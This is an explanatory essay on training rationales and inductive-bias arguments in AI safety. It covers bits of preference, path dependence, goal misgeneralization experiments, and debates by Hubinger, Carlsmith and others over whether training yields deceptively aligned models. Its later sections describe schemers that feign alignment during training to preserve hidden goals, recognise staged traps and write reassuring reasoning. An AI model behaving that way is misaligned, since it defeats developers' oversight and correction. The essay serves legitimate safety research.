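# How Much Credence a Training Rationale Should Place on Inductive-Bias Arguments

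## What a training rationale is and what can support it

A training rationale is the argument that a given way of training an AI system will produce the kind of model its developers want. Developers need such an argument because nobody writes the inner workings of a modern neural network by hand. Instead, developers choose an architecture, training data and a score for good performance, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps until the score is high. The resulting model does well on the training data, but developers cannot tell from the score how it does so or how it will behave on inputs unlike those data.

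Suppose a developer trains a network to answer questions honestly, with human graders marking the answers. Training might produce a model that reports what its own picture of the world implies, or one that gives whatever answer the graders would mark as correct. As long as the graders can check every answer, the two models give the same answers and get the same marks. They differ later, on questions where the graders are mistaken. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several models fit all the training evidence but behave differently elsewhere. The developer has seen only the training, so they need some further reason to expect the honest model, and they need to judge how much credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that reason deserves when safety depends on it.

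### Goals, constraints and nudges

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger introduced this vocabulary in a 2021 post, "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?". The description here follows later accounts of the framework, including *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which presents its proposal as a "training story" with two parts. The training goal is a description of how the desired model works inside and why such a model would be safe and useful. The training rationale is the argument that the training setup will produce a model that meets this goal.

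The goal concerns inner workings because the honest model and the grader-pleasing model behave the same way in training. "Answers correctly in training" therefore can't serve as the goal, but "consults its own picture of the world and reports what it finds" might. Setting a goal also means making the demanding claim that every model that fits the description is safe, including ones the designers never pictured.

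Summaries of the 2021 post divide the rationale further into constraints and nudges. A constraint is a condition that every model the training can produce must satisfy. For example, the model must be something the chosen architecture can implement, and if training continues until no errors remain, it must also fit all the training data. A nudge is a reason to expect training to produce the desired model rather than another that satisfies the same constraints.

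A little notation makes the division of labour plain. Let $C$ be the set of models that satisfy the constraints, $G$ the part of $C$ that meets the training goal, and $w(m)$ the weight with which the training process tends towards model $m$. Then

$$P(\text{goal met}) = \frac{\sum_{m \in G} w(m)}{\sum_{m \in C} w(m)}.$$

Constraints determine which models are in the denominator. If they remove every model outside $G$, the fraction equals 1 and the rationale is complete. Otherwise the fraction depends on the weights, and a nudge is a claim about the weights. Most such claims appeal to inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to pick some models over others that fit the data equally well. An inductive-bias argument is a prediction, based on this tendency, of which model training will produce. The reason given is often that the desired model is the simplest one that fits.

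### Colour or shape

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra gives an example with an invented category, the "thneeb". Every thneeb in the training pictures is red and has the same shape. The choice is then between two new objects, one with the same shape in another colour and one that is red but has a different shape. Most people pick the object with the familiar shape as the thneeb, but a network trained on the pictures would probably pick the red one.

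The training data rule out any model that mislabels a training picture, but they don't determine how a model labels objects whose colour and shape don't match. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) formalises this. $X_{ij}$ is a picture with colour $i$ and shape $j$, and the model is trained only on pictures $X_{ii}$, each labelled $i$. A model that follows colour labels $X_{ij}$ as $i$, while a model that follows shape labels it as $j$. Both label every training picture correctly, but they give different labels to every picture where $i \neq j$.

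These are two of the $3^6 = 729$ rules that fit the training data without error. With three colours and three shapes, training covers three of the nine combinations, and each of the other six could take any of three labels. The data do not favour the colour rule over any of the other 728.

The prediction of colour comes from the nudge, a separate premise that stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, finds a colour-recogniser more easily than a shape-recogniser. Once it has found one, no training error remains to push the network towards shape. Cotra concedes that nobody really knows why colour is easier to find, and points out that a network that settles on colour has different starting assumptions from the people who trained it but has made no logical error.

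Scimeca and colleagues tested a version of the case with computer-drawn figures whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all agreed with the label. They trained three quite different architectures from ten random starting points each. When they then showed the networks pictures where the cues disagreed and scored the answers by colour, accuracy was near 100% for all three architectures. Two of the architectures scored no better than chance by any other cue, while the third also learned some scale, shape and orientation. When the experimenters removed colour from the set of agreeing cues, scale became the dominant cue. They attribute these preferences to simplicity, arguing that colour has a shorter description than the other cues and that solutions built on cues with short descriptions fill more of the space of possible parameter settings.

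So in this setup the nudge predicts well. Two further findings limit how far anyone should carry it.

In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, the agreeing cues were ethnicity, gender and age. The networks leaned towards ethnicity, but none of the three cues accounted for their perfect accuracy on the training combinations, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned an unlabelled cue. A training rationale can miss a candidate in the same way, because it can compare only those its author has thought of. Suppose the author correctly believes that training favours the wanted model over its one known rival by 9 to 1, and so puts 90% on it. If an overlooked candidate is as likely as the wanted one, the true figure is 9 in 19, or about 47%.

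The premise that networks prefer colour may also not hold in general. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports experiments on convolutional networks, a standard design for images, that controlled the strength and noisiness of each feature. The networks preferred the feature with the stronger signal and less noise, whether that was texture, shape or colour. The preference for colour may therefore reflect datasets in which colour is the strongest and least noisy cue. General claims in this area have changed before. Scimeca and colleagues took it as established that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rely heavily on texture. The more recent *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* attributes part of that belief to the design of the original experiment, and finds that the networks rely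 mostly on local features of shape. Neither result overturns the colour finding in its own setup, but they make it risky to apply the premise to a new setup without checking.

A developer who wants a shape-recogniser can avoid relying on a nudge by adding blue thneebs and red non-thneebs to the training set. The colour rule then makes errors in training, so it is ruled out by a constraint instead. This is easy because anyone can draw a picture in which colour and shape point to different labels, and label it correctly. To do the same for an honest question-answerer, the developer would need questions that the graders get wrong and to which the developer knows the right answer. Those are harder to find, which is why nudges matter more for advanced systems than for toy classifiers.

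### A purely predictive language model

Hubinger and colleagues apply the same structure to large language models, which developers first train to predict the next fragment of text. Their training goal is a purely predictive model. Such a model contains a picture of the world and of its "camera", the process by which events become text in the training data, and it outputs the text that this process would most probably produce next. It does not choose outputs for their effects, even to make its own later predictions easier. The model would be useful because a user could ask it to predict, say, what human researchers would write about a hard problem. On this account, it would be safe if users were careful about what they asked it to predict and, in particular, did not ask it to predict other AI systems.

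Many other kinds of model could produce the same fluent text. Hubinger and colleagues list nine, starting from the constraint that the model must predict well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at human level or above.

| Candidate | Does it meet the constraint? |
|---|---|
| Loose collection of heuristics | No: predicting people takes some degree of optimisation |
| Model of which text fragments follow which | No: predicting text well requires a model of the world |
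| Simulator of one human at a time | No: what people write depends on their surroundings |
| Agent pursuing a proxy such as grammatical correctness | No: the proxy eventually predicts worse than real prediction |
| Agent minimising its training error | Yes |
| Agent maximising its long-run predictive accuracy | Yes |
| Deceptive agent seeking power | Yes |
| General inductor, which weighs every possible source of its data | Yes |
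| Predictive model with a fixed, physical camera (the training goal) | Yes |

The constraint is weaker than it appears in the table. Hubinger and colleagues think that proxy-pursuing agents are plausible early in training and expect further training to remove them, so the fourth exclusion holds only if training goes far enough. Even if every exclusion holds, five candidates remain. One is a deceptive agent, which predicts well in training because doing so serves some other goal.

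From here on, the rationale relies on training favoring simpler models. Every surviving candidate must contain a good model of the world, so Hubinger and colleagues compare only what each needs beyond that. The goal "predict the next piece of text" adds almost nothing, while a goal such as "satisfy human preferences" would add a great deal, since the candidate would have to specify what human preferences are, or at least where to find them in its world model. A deceptive agent can have a very simple goal of its own, which gives it an advantage over a model that has to encode human preferences, but most of that advantage disappears against a model that only has to encode prediction.

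This fairly modest conclusion puts the wanted model roughly level with its most dangerous rival on simplicity. An older proposal, Microscope AI, depends on a stronger claim. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested training a predictor and studying the concepts inside it, without ever using it to act. According to later accounts of Hubinger's 2021 treatment, the rationale for this proposal assumes that the simplest algorithm that fits the data is a pure predictor that uses concepts humans can understand.

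The camera weakens even the modest version. The simplest way for a model to handle its camera is probably to be the general inductor in the table, which allows for every conceivable source of its data, including simulated ones. Hubinger and colleagues want to avoid that model, but excluding simulated sources takes extra specification. A deceptive agent can skip this because it can work out, while running, whichever account of the camera serves its ends. However, it needs some way of tracking how well its own goal is going, which also takes specification. The comparison depends on whether excluding simulated sources or tracking the goal is shorter to describe. Hubinger and colleagues do not settle this, though they suggest that developers could help the wanted model by keeping the data collection as simple as possible.

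The argument also covers only the first stage of training. Developers usually then fine-tune a language model with rewards based on human judgements, which requires the model to encode a description of the rewarded behaviour. That description could easily be longer than a simple goal combined with the ability to guess what earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model fine-tuned this way is still a predictor.

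Transparency checks, which inspect a model's internal workings, are meant to fill the gap that the nudge leaves. A check acts as a constraint if the developer discards every model that fails it, since this limits which models reach users. If the developer only looks at the results, the check still provides evidence about whether the nudge worked. Either use improves on a rationale based on inductive bias alone, which has to be right before training begins and gives the developer no way to find out that it was wrong.

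### What the framework replaced

An earlier scheme had no separate place for any of this. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment means that people would like a model that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment means that training would produce a model that pursues it. Training competitiveness means that a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

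Later accounts give two reasons for the change. The four headings helped raise open questions but did not yield a list of the assumptions that must hold for a proposal to work. They also fitted some proposals badly. Microscope AI, for example, does not aim to produce a model that pursues an objective, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model's objective is good.

Hubinger's 2020 discussion of reinforcement learning with transparency tools illustrates the problem with relying on assumptions about inductive biases. In the section on inner alignment, he wrote that "we don't understand our models' inductive biases very well", but thought it entirely possible that those biases would work against the unwanted models. In the later framework, that possibility is the nudge, and it needs an argument that specifies which biases would work against which rival models, and how strongly. The proposal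 also lacks a proper training goal, because it describes an environment that rewards cooperation but not how a cooperative agent would work internally.

Stating the nudge as a separate premise lets people dispute it directly. Some hold that inductive-bias arguments are too speculative to support a claim of safety. Others reply that constraints alone never single out the wanted model in realistic cases, so every rationale relies on a nudge, stated or not. The hybrid answer is to give the nudge reduced credence and add constraints and checks that would prevent harm if it turned out to be false.

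## How to measure the strength of a nudge

The claim that training favours the wanted model could mean that this model turns up in 51 training runs out of 100, or in all but one run in a million, so a safety argument needs a figure. People usually quantify the claim by treating the inductive bias as a prior probability, the probability of each model before accounting for the training data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) takes this Bayesian view, describing inductive biases as the assumptions about the desired function that come before any observations.

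Let $W$ be the wanted model, $U$ an unwanted rival and $D$ the training data. Bayes' rule, written for odds, is

$$\frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(D \mid U)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(U)}.$$

The left side is the odds after training. On the right, the first factor compares how well the two models fit the data, and the second is the prior odds. If both models fit equally well, the first factor equals 1 and the odds after training equal the prior odds. More data of the same kind won't change this, so a million more pictures of red thneebs with the usual shape would leave the odds between the colour rule and the shape rule the same.

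Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation. Bayes' rule is a model of what training does, and it may be a poor one.

### Bits of preference

Prior odds can be enormous or tiny, so it is convenient to take their logarithm:

$$b = \log_2 \frac{P(W)}{P(U)}.$$

Each bit of preference doubles the odds. A nudge of 9 to 1 is about 3.2 bits, even odds are zero bits, and a negative $b$ means that training favours the rival.

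Suppose $b = -10$. The odds on the wanted model are then 1 to 1,024, a probability of just under 0.1%. A developer who wants 99% confidence needs odds of 99 to 1, which are $99 \times 1{,}024 = 101{,}376$ times higher. Reaching them takes about 16.6 bits of pressure towards the wanted model, the first 10 of which only bring it to even odds.

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes the alignment problem in bits. He thinks developers are some number of bits "underwater", meaning that training by default favours the unwanted model by that much. Ten bits would be fairly good news, since a modest technique such as ensembling (combining several models) might make up the difference. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to change the training process fundamentally. Hubinger says it is unclear where the true number falls between such figures.

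| Disadvantage | Probability of wanted model | Bits needed for 50% | Bits needed for 99% | Bits needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% | 0 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 bits | 11% | 3 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 10 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 bits | about $10^{-3010}$ | 10,000 | 10,006.6 | 10,010.0 |

The choice of confidence level hardly matters in the bottom row, because nearly all of the bits are needed to reach even odds. It matters more in the 10-bit row, where going from 50% to 99% takes two fifths of the total.

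The same units apply to anything that changes the odds. If 95% of wanted models and 5% of unwanted ones pass a transparency check, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is wanted by 19, which is worth 4.2 bits. Four such checks would be enough for the 10-bit case if their errors were independent, but that is an optimistic assumption for tools built on similar ideas. The 10,000-bit case would need more than 2,300 checks.

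### Soft and hard biases

In the same notation, a constraint against $U$ is a prior probability of zero. If $P(U) = 0$, no finite amount of pressure towards $U$ can raise its probability above zero. A nudge against $U$ leaves it some probability, so a constraint is the limit of increasingly strong nudges.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), draws this distinction for machine learning in general. A "restriction bias" removes solutions from consideration, while a "soft inductive bias" makes some less likely without excluding any. His running example is a polynomial $f(x,w) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j$ of high order $J$, fitted by minimising

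$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first term measures misfit to the data. The second penalises large coefficients, more heavily for higher powers of $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients pass through every point, but the line has the smallest penalty because it uses no powers above the first. A developer could get the same line by allowing only first-order polynomials. But if new data curve, only the penalised model can add a quadratic term to fit them.

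Wilson prefers soft biases to restrictions, which he considers unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Some of his evidence comes from networks with a soft preference for symmetry. After training on a small amount of data, they often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and they did much better where the real symmetry was only approximate.

Soft biases work well in Wilson's examples because the data can reinforce a correct preference and override a mistaken one. A training rationale can't rely on this when the wanted and unwanted models agree on all the training data. The data then can't change the preference between them, so a soft bias stays as strong as it was at the start. The flexibility that makes soft biases attractive for accuracy also leaves the unwanted model available.

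A bias on a property such as speed can be a hard cap or a soft preference. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many steps in sequence, which rules out every algorithm that needs more. Among the algorithms that fit, the cap doesn't favour those that need fewer steps. A soft bias towards speed would lower an algorithm's probability a little for every step it takes. Hubinger says that speed has traditionally entered machine learning more as a hard cap than as a soft bias, but he allows for both. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes a procedure that combines them, in which developers would start with very few passes through the network per action and add more only if performance was too poor. Each stage has a hard cap, and the search for the lowest workable cap favours fast algorithms.

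A restriction can also be weaker than its design suggests. The architecture of a convolutional network is supposed to make it respond the same way wherever an object sits in a picture. Wilson reports that artefacts of image sampling break this rule in practice, and that trained vision transformers sometimes follow it more closely, even though their architecture doesn't impose it. A developer who enters $P(U) = 0$ because of a design therefore needs to check that the implementation enforces the restriction.

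### What the number counts

In the three-by-three version of the thneeb example, 729 rules fit the training data. If each rule has equal prior weight, the colour rule starts 9.5 bits behind the other 728 combined. If networks trained on these pictures settled on the colour rule 99 times in 100, it would instead be 6.6 bits ahead, a difference of 16.1 bits. Both calculations are correct, but the first counts functions (rules from inputs to outputs), while the second reflects how a particular kind of network arrives at them.

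One measure based more directly on the network counts parameter settings, since many settings can compute the same function. If $p(w)$ is a prior over settings, the prior probability of a function is the total probability of the settings that implement it. Functions with many implementations thus get more weight, even if every setting is equally likely. Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues as evidence that a Gaussian prior over parameters accounts for most of what gradient descent finds.

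The choice of $p(w)$ matters a great deal. Wilson cites a standard textbook by Christopher Bishop, which reported that Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that treated the coefficients of all powers alike. With a prior that shrinks the higher coefficients more, the same comparison could have favoured a polynomial of arbitrarily high order.

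A third option is to measure program length. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$ of a model $h$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. Under a prior proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, each additional bit of program length halves a model's probability, which amounts to one bit of preference. The choice of language matters because switching languages can change the gap between two models by as much as the combined length of the translators between the two languages. A 10-bit lead could easily disappear in such a switch, but a 10,000-bit lead would survive unless the translators ran to thousands of bits.

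It is tempting to support the program-length prior by pointing out that simple models generalise well. Wilson presents a theorem to this effect. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error $R(h)$ and the average error $\hat{R}(h)$ on $n$ independent examples satisfy

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta\,P(h)\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible errors. If $P(h)$ favours short programs, then short programs get the tighter guarantees. But Wilson notes that any prior can go into the formula, including one that the training process does not use. The theorem is therefore no evidence that training prefers short programs. It also concerns new examples drawn like the old ones, and on those the wanted and unwanted models may agree completely.

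A training process might also favour properties other than short program length. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* lists running time, the number of gates in an equivalent circuit and the depth of that circuit. Combining two of these measures requires choosing their relative weight. Suppose one model stores a useful fact in 40 bits, while another works it out each time in 1,000 steps. If each step lowers a model's prior probability as much as 0.01 bits of code, the prior favours the second model by 30 bits. At 0.1 bits per step, it favours the first by 60. Anyone who argues from both simplicity and speed is assuming some such weight, and changing it can reverse the result.

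The measured strength also depends on whether one compares single models or classes of models. Hubinger's talk first counts how many models each class contains, then compares only the simplest member of each, on the grounds that this approximates the whole class well under a simplicity prior. The approximation can still be off by several bits. A class with one 100-bit model and a thousand 105-bit models has about 32 times the weight of its simplest member, so the approximation understates the class's weight by about 5 bits. That error is negligible if the gap between two classes is 10,000 bits, but it is half the gap if they differ by only 10.

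### Path dependence

Everything so far compares finished models. This may leave out an important factor called path dependence, which is the degree to which the final model depends on the route training took and not only on the data and the architecture. A network is trained through many small changes, and an early change can affect which later ones are available.

Hubinger describes two extremes of path dependence. When it is high, runs of the same training setup can end in very different models. To compare two candidate models, one has to ask how many changes lead to each and how much each change improves performance. When path dependence is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happened early on, and properties of the finished model, such as its simplicity, determine which solution that is. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he considered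 both possible and thought reality could fall in between.

Whether training runs vary affects what a figure like "1 to 1,024" means. If they do, it can be a frequency, meaning that roughly one run in a thousand produces the wanted model. A developer with a reliable test for that model could then keep retraining until one appeared. If all runs converge on the same model, the odds instead express someone's uncertainty about which model that is, and retraining would only produce it again. So two people can agree on the number of bits and still disagree about whether retraining would help.

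### When the candidates do not fit equally well

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* assumes that if two models perform equally well, training will usually pick the one that the inductive biases favour. This does not imply the stronger claim that training first discards every model that falls short of the best possible score, then uses its biases to choose among the rest. Critics of the stronger claim argue that fit has no such absolute priority, because if it did, a network that memorised every mislabelled example would always beat a simpler one that failed to fit a few of them.

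The critics' main evidence is an experiment with a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained 15 networks to find cheese using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. During training, the cheese for network $n$ was always somewhere in the $n \times n$ block of squares at the top right of the maze. With $n = 1$, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earned identical rewards. When the experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, that network ignored it and went to the corner.

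With $n = 5$, the cheese is no longer always in the corner, so an agent that simply walks there will often miss it. The critics say that, on the filter picture, training should discard the corner-seeker and leave an agent that always goes to the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the $n = 5$ network on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged and the cheese lay outside the training block.

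The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in the rest it went to the top-right corner or to neither. It was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the fork, measured either along the route or in a straight line. A statistical model using only these three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could often send the agent somewhere else by changing a single value in one of them.

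The project's original write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, rejects the explanation that the agent had too little training. It also emphasises that straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after the analysis accounted for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to an agent that maximised discounted reward.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that training would produce either a pure cheese-seeker or a pure corner-seeker. It is weaker evidence against the filter. An agent that heads for the top-right block and then goes to any cheese it sees nearby would collect the cheese in every training maze. A strict filter would therefore keep it, and the inductive biases would determine what it does when the cheese is elsewhere. All of the mazes in the analysis had the cheese outside the training block, so they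 cannot show whether the agent was giving up reward in training. The mistake may have been to list two goals as the candidates when the real candidates were complete ways of behaving, including mixtures. The 71.4% figure is how often one network went to the cheese. Bits of preference concern which network training produces, so the figure should not be read as a 71.4% chance that training yields a cheese-seeker.

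There are better reasons to give up the strict filter. Bayes' rule never required it, since its first factor can take any value. In bits,

$$\log_2 \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = b + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{P(d_i \mid W)}{P(d_i \mid U)},$$

where the sum runs over independent training examples $d_i$. Fit and bias are two terms of one total, as in Wilson's polynomial, so a small advantage in one can lose to a large advantage in the other. Examples on which the two models disagree are powerful here. If $W$ gives the correct answer a probability of 99% and $U$ gives it 1%, each such example is worth 6.6 bits. Three of them turn a 10-bit disadvantage into a 99.9% probability, and about 1,510 would do for 10,000 bits what 16.6 bits do in the smaller case. The calculation leaves out a third candidate, a version of $U$ that has memorised the awkward examples as exceptions. That model fits everything,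 and only the extra complexity of the exceptions counts against it.

Real training may give such examples less weight than Bayes' rule does, particularly when they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses training that stops once the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. Suppose that pursuing a proxy goal can lose more than $C$ in true reward in a share $\alpha$ of training situations, and loses nothing in the rest. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy pursues the proxy perfectly and still counts as well trained. If the share rises to $\beta$ in deployment, that policy falls short there by more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\beta = 90\%$ and $C = 0.5$, a loss of at most 0.01 in training can become a loss of more than 0.45 in deployment.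 So fit only narrows the options to policies within the tolerance, and inductive biases determine which of those training finds. The theorem shows that the bad policy is possible, but not how likely training is to find it.

A few separating examples are sometimes enough to overcome much of a bias. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. These agents learned to run to the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. The $5 \times 5$ block in the maze also covers 20% of each side in the largest mazes, yet the agent there was still drawn to the corner. The amount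 of variation in the data is thus a poor guide to how many bits of bias it will overcome.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the fixed set of training situations with an adversary that keeps selecting those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable result against an ideal adversary is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in deployment, whatever the mix of situations. This gives the fit term weight in cases where the true goal and the proxy diverge, but the method needs a reliable reward in those cases. The developer of the honest question-answerer lacks that reward wherever the graders are mistaken, so the fit term stays near zero there and the odds depend on $b$.

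## What inductive-bias arguments conclude about deceptive alignment

Among the cases where training leaves the odds dependent only on $b$, deceptive alignment worries people most. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because good behaviour serves that goal, for instance by giving the developers no reason to change it.

Several careful people have tried to work out from inductive biases whether training will produce deceptively aligned models. Hubinger concludes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that by default it will. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a probability of about 25% for one kind of advanced system. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggest 0.1% or less. They all had broadly the same facts about neural networks, so their disagreement is a good test of inductive-bias arguments.

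### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Deceptive alignment is narrower than dishonesty. A language model that has often seen programmers make the same mistake may repeat it, even if it could in some sense write the correct code, but it has no ulterior motive. Hubinger borrows Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want the child to be pleased with them, or schemers, who want control of the company for their own ends and, if they are good at scheming, behave in the interview just as a saint would.

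Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that seeks reward in training so that it or other AI systems can gain power later. A schemer needs situational awareness, meaning it understands the process training it. It must also care about something beyond the episode (roughly, the stretch of time over which training rewards it), and earning reward now must be a good way to get that thing. Carlsmith finds the case for situational awareness fairly strong in systems that act in the real world, but he is much less sure about the other two conditions.

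Hubinger argues that "training" should include everything up to the first moment when the model could do catastrophic harm before anyone could correct it, even if that moment comes after release. Until then, a deceptive model has reason to act exactly as an aligned one does, so continuing to train it after release would not necessarily expose it.

Developers can also stage false opportunities for a model to misbehave. Hubinger expects these traps to catch some early deceptive models and thinks people should set them. Misbehaviour in a trap is real evidence about the model. However, more capable models will get better at recognising traps, and he doubts that retraining on the failures would help much. He expects retraining to make a deceptive model more cautious rather than replace its goal, because caution is the smaller change. He is equally doubtful about reading the model's written reasoning,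 because a deceptive model can write whatever reassures the reader.

### Three models with perfect scores

Hubinger starts by assuming that the training environment is so varied and difficult that no model can do well without fully understanding what the developers want. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin would fail in this environment, because the developers would have moved the coin and varied the training to expose every other confusion of this sort.

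Three kinds of model can still score perfectly. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built into it. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal and does what the developers want in order to get through training. Hubinger illustrates them with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which three people follow the Bible perfectly. Christ follows it because he already wants what God wants, Luther because he is devoted to the text, and Pascal because he wants to avoid hell.

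Hubinger says that the list is not exhaustive and that real models will probably be a messy mix of all three. Carlsmith's list includes two kinds of model that are neither aligned nor scheming. One pursues reward for its own sake, and the other pursues a mistaken goal that training never distinguished from the right one.

### The path argument

If path dependence is high, the result depends on which kind of model gradient descent reaches most easily. Hubinger traces one likely path to each kind, but admits that a proper analysis would add up all the paths. Each path starts from a model with rough proxies for what the developers want, such as "go right" instead of "get the coin".

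To become internally aligned, the model must perfect these proxies before it understands its own training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because refining a proxy brings diminishing returns, and on hard tasks most of the early improvement comes from learning about the world. He makes an exception for very simple objectives such as predicting text, where a perfect proxy may be easy to learn.

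In the usual case, the model soon has a world model that describes what the developers want better than its proxies do. Any change that connects its behaviour to that description will raise its score. In corrigible alignment, gradient descent replaces the proxies with a pointer to the right part of the world model. This pointer is hard to get exactly right. "What this person says" and "what is stored on this computer" are both nearly right, but each scores lower in some cases. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, and keeps following it even after learning that it is not its mother.

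Deceptive alignment does not require a pointer to the developers' wishes. Gradient descent keeps the model's existing proxy goals and extends them into the future, so a model whose goal was to get coins in the current level now has the goal of getting coins indefinitely. If the model understands its training, it can infer that the way to get them is to do whatever training rewards until it is free to act. It then uses everything it knows about the developers' wishes, including anything it learns later. The content of its goal no longer affects its score, so training does not push the goal to change. Hubinger concludes that this path is the shortest and improves performance fastest.

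Carlsmith takes this story seriously but raises several doubts about it. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve performance, and making a goal slightly longer-term may not help until the goal extends far enough ahead to make scheming worthwhile. The intended goal may also be closer to the model's starting point than Hubinger supposes, because the model had to earn its early rewards without scheming, so its habits are already roughly directed at the rewarded task. If the model is a tangle of such habits, with no separate goal to adjust, turning it into a schemer could take a lot of work.

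Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with another objection. If which goal a schemer has doesn't affect its score, other pressures in training can change the goal. A model that foresees this has less reason to try to protect its goal by acting aligned. In Hubinger's account, this same premise makes deception stable, but it also weakens one of the main motives for deception.

### The simplicity argument

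If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished model matter. Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. Its complexity is then roughly

$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimiser}) + K(\text{goal}).$$

As with the predictive models, Hubinger assumes the world model is equally complex in each case. He assumes the same of the optimiser, since all three kinds of model must solve the same tasks, and compares only the goals. The internally aligned model has to store a full description of what the developers want, and the corrigibly aligned model has to store an adequate pointer to it. The deceptive model needs only the simplest long-term goal, because it can work out what the developers want while it runs. As the training objective gets more complicated, the two aligned models become more complex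 while the deceptive model does not, so for a complicated enough objective the deceptive model is the simplest of the three.

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer saves by having a simpler goal than an aligned model. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model's capacity. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. The aligned model needs extra parameters only to use that concept as its goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, it can label each of them with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the right one takes about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

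Carlsmith concludes that the simplicity advantage is probably tiny. How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for useful work, and 50 spare parameters would hardly improve the score. If training picked models in proportion to a program-length prior, 50 bits would mean odds of $2^{50}$ to 1, or about a million billion to one, but he does not assume that it does.

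Carlsmith also notes that if simplicity bias were very strong and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a network trained only to collect gold coins should end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He doubts that it would. A defender of the simplicity argument could reply that concepts used heavily in training become easier to adopt as goals, but this would make the developers' intended goal easier to adopt too.

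The division into three parts is open to dispute. Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning might need additional parameters, so the goal may not be the only term that differs. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate slot for the goal. They argue that a procedure that can serve any goal has to retain a lot of information that is useless for the current one, whereas networks trained end to end on a task tend to do better by specialising. One commenter on their essay objected that evolution also shaped organisms end to end, and organisms turned out very modular.

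### The speed argument

A deceptive model has to reason from "I want coins" to "I should do what the developers want for now" before it can start on the task. Hubinger agrees that this extra reasoning counts against deception.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* combines this cost with the simplicity argument by comparing three short programs. The honest program stores a good proxy for the rewarded goal and pursues it. A fast deceptive program stores that proxy too, along with a secret goal and a test for whether training is over. It is both longer and slower than the honest program, so it loses on both counts. A simple deceptive program stores only its secret goal and works out the rest each time it runs, which makes it shorter but slower. If it saves $\Delta c$ bits of description and takes $\Delta t$ extra steps, the combined bias favours honesty when

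$$\lambda\,\Delta t > \Delta c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of bits that one step is worth.

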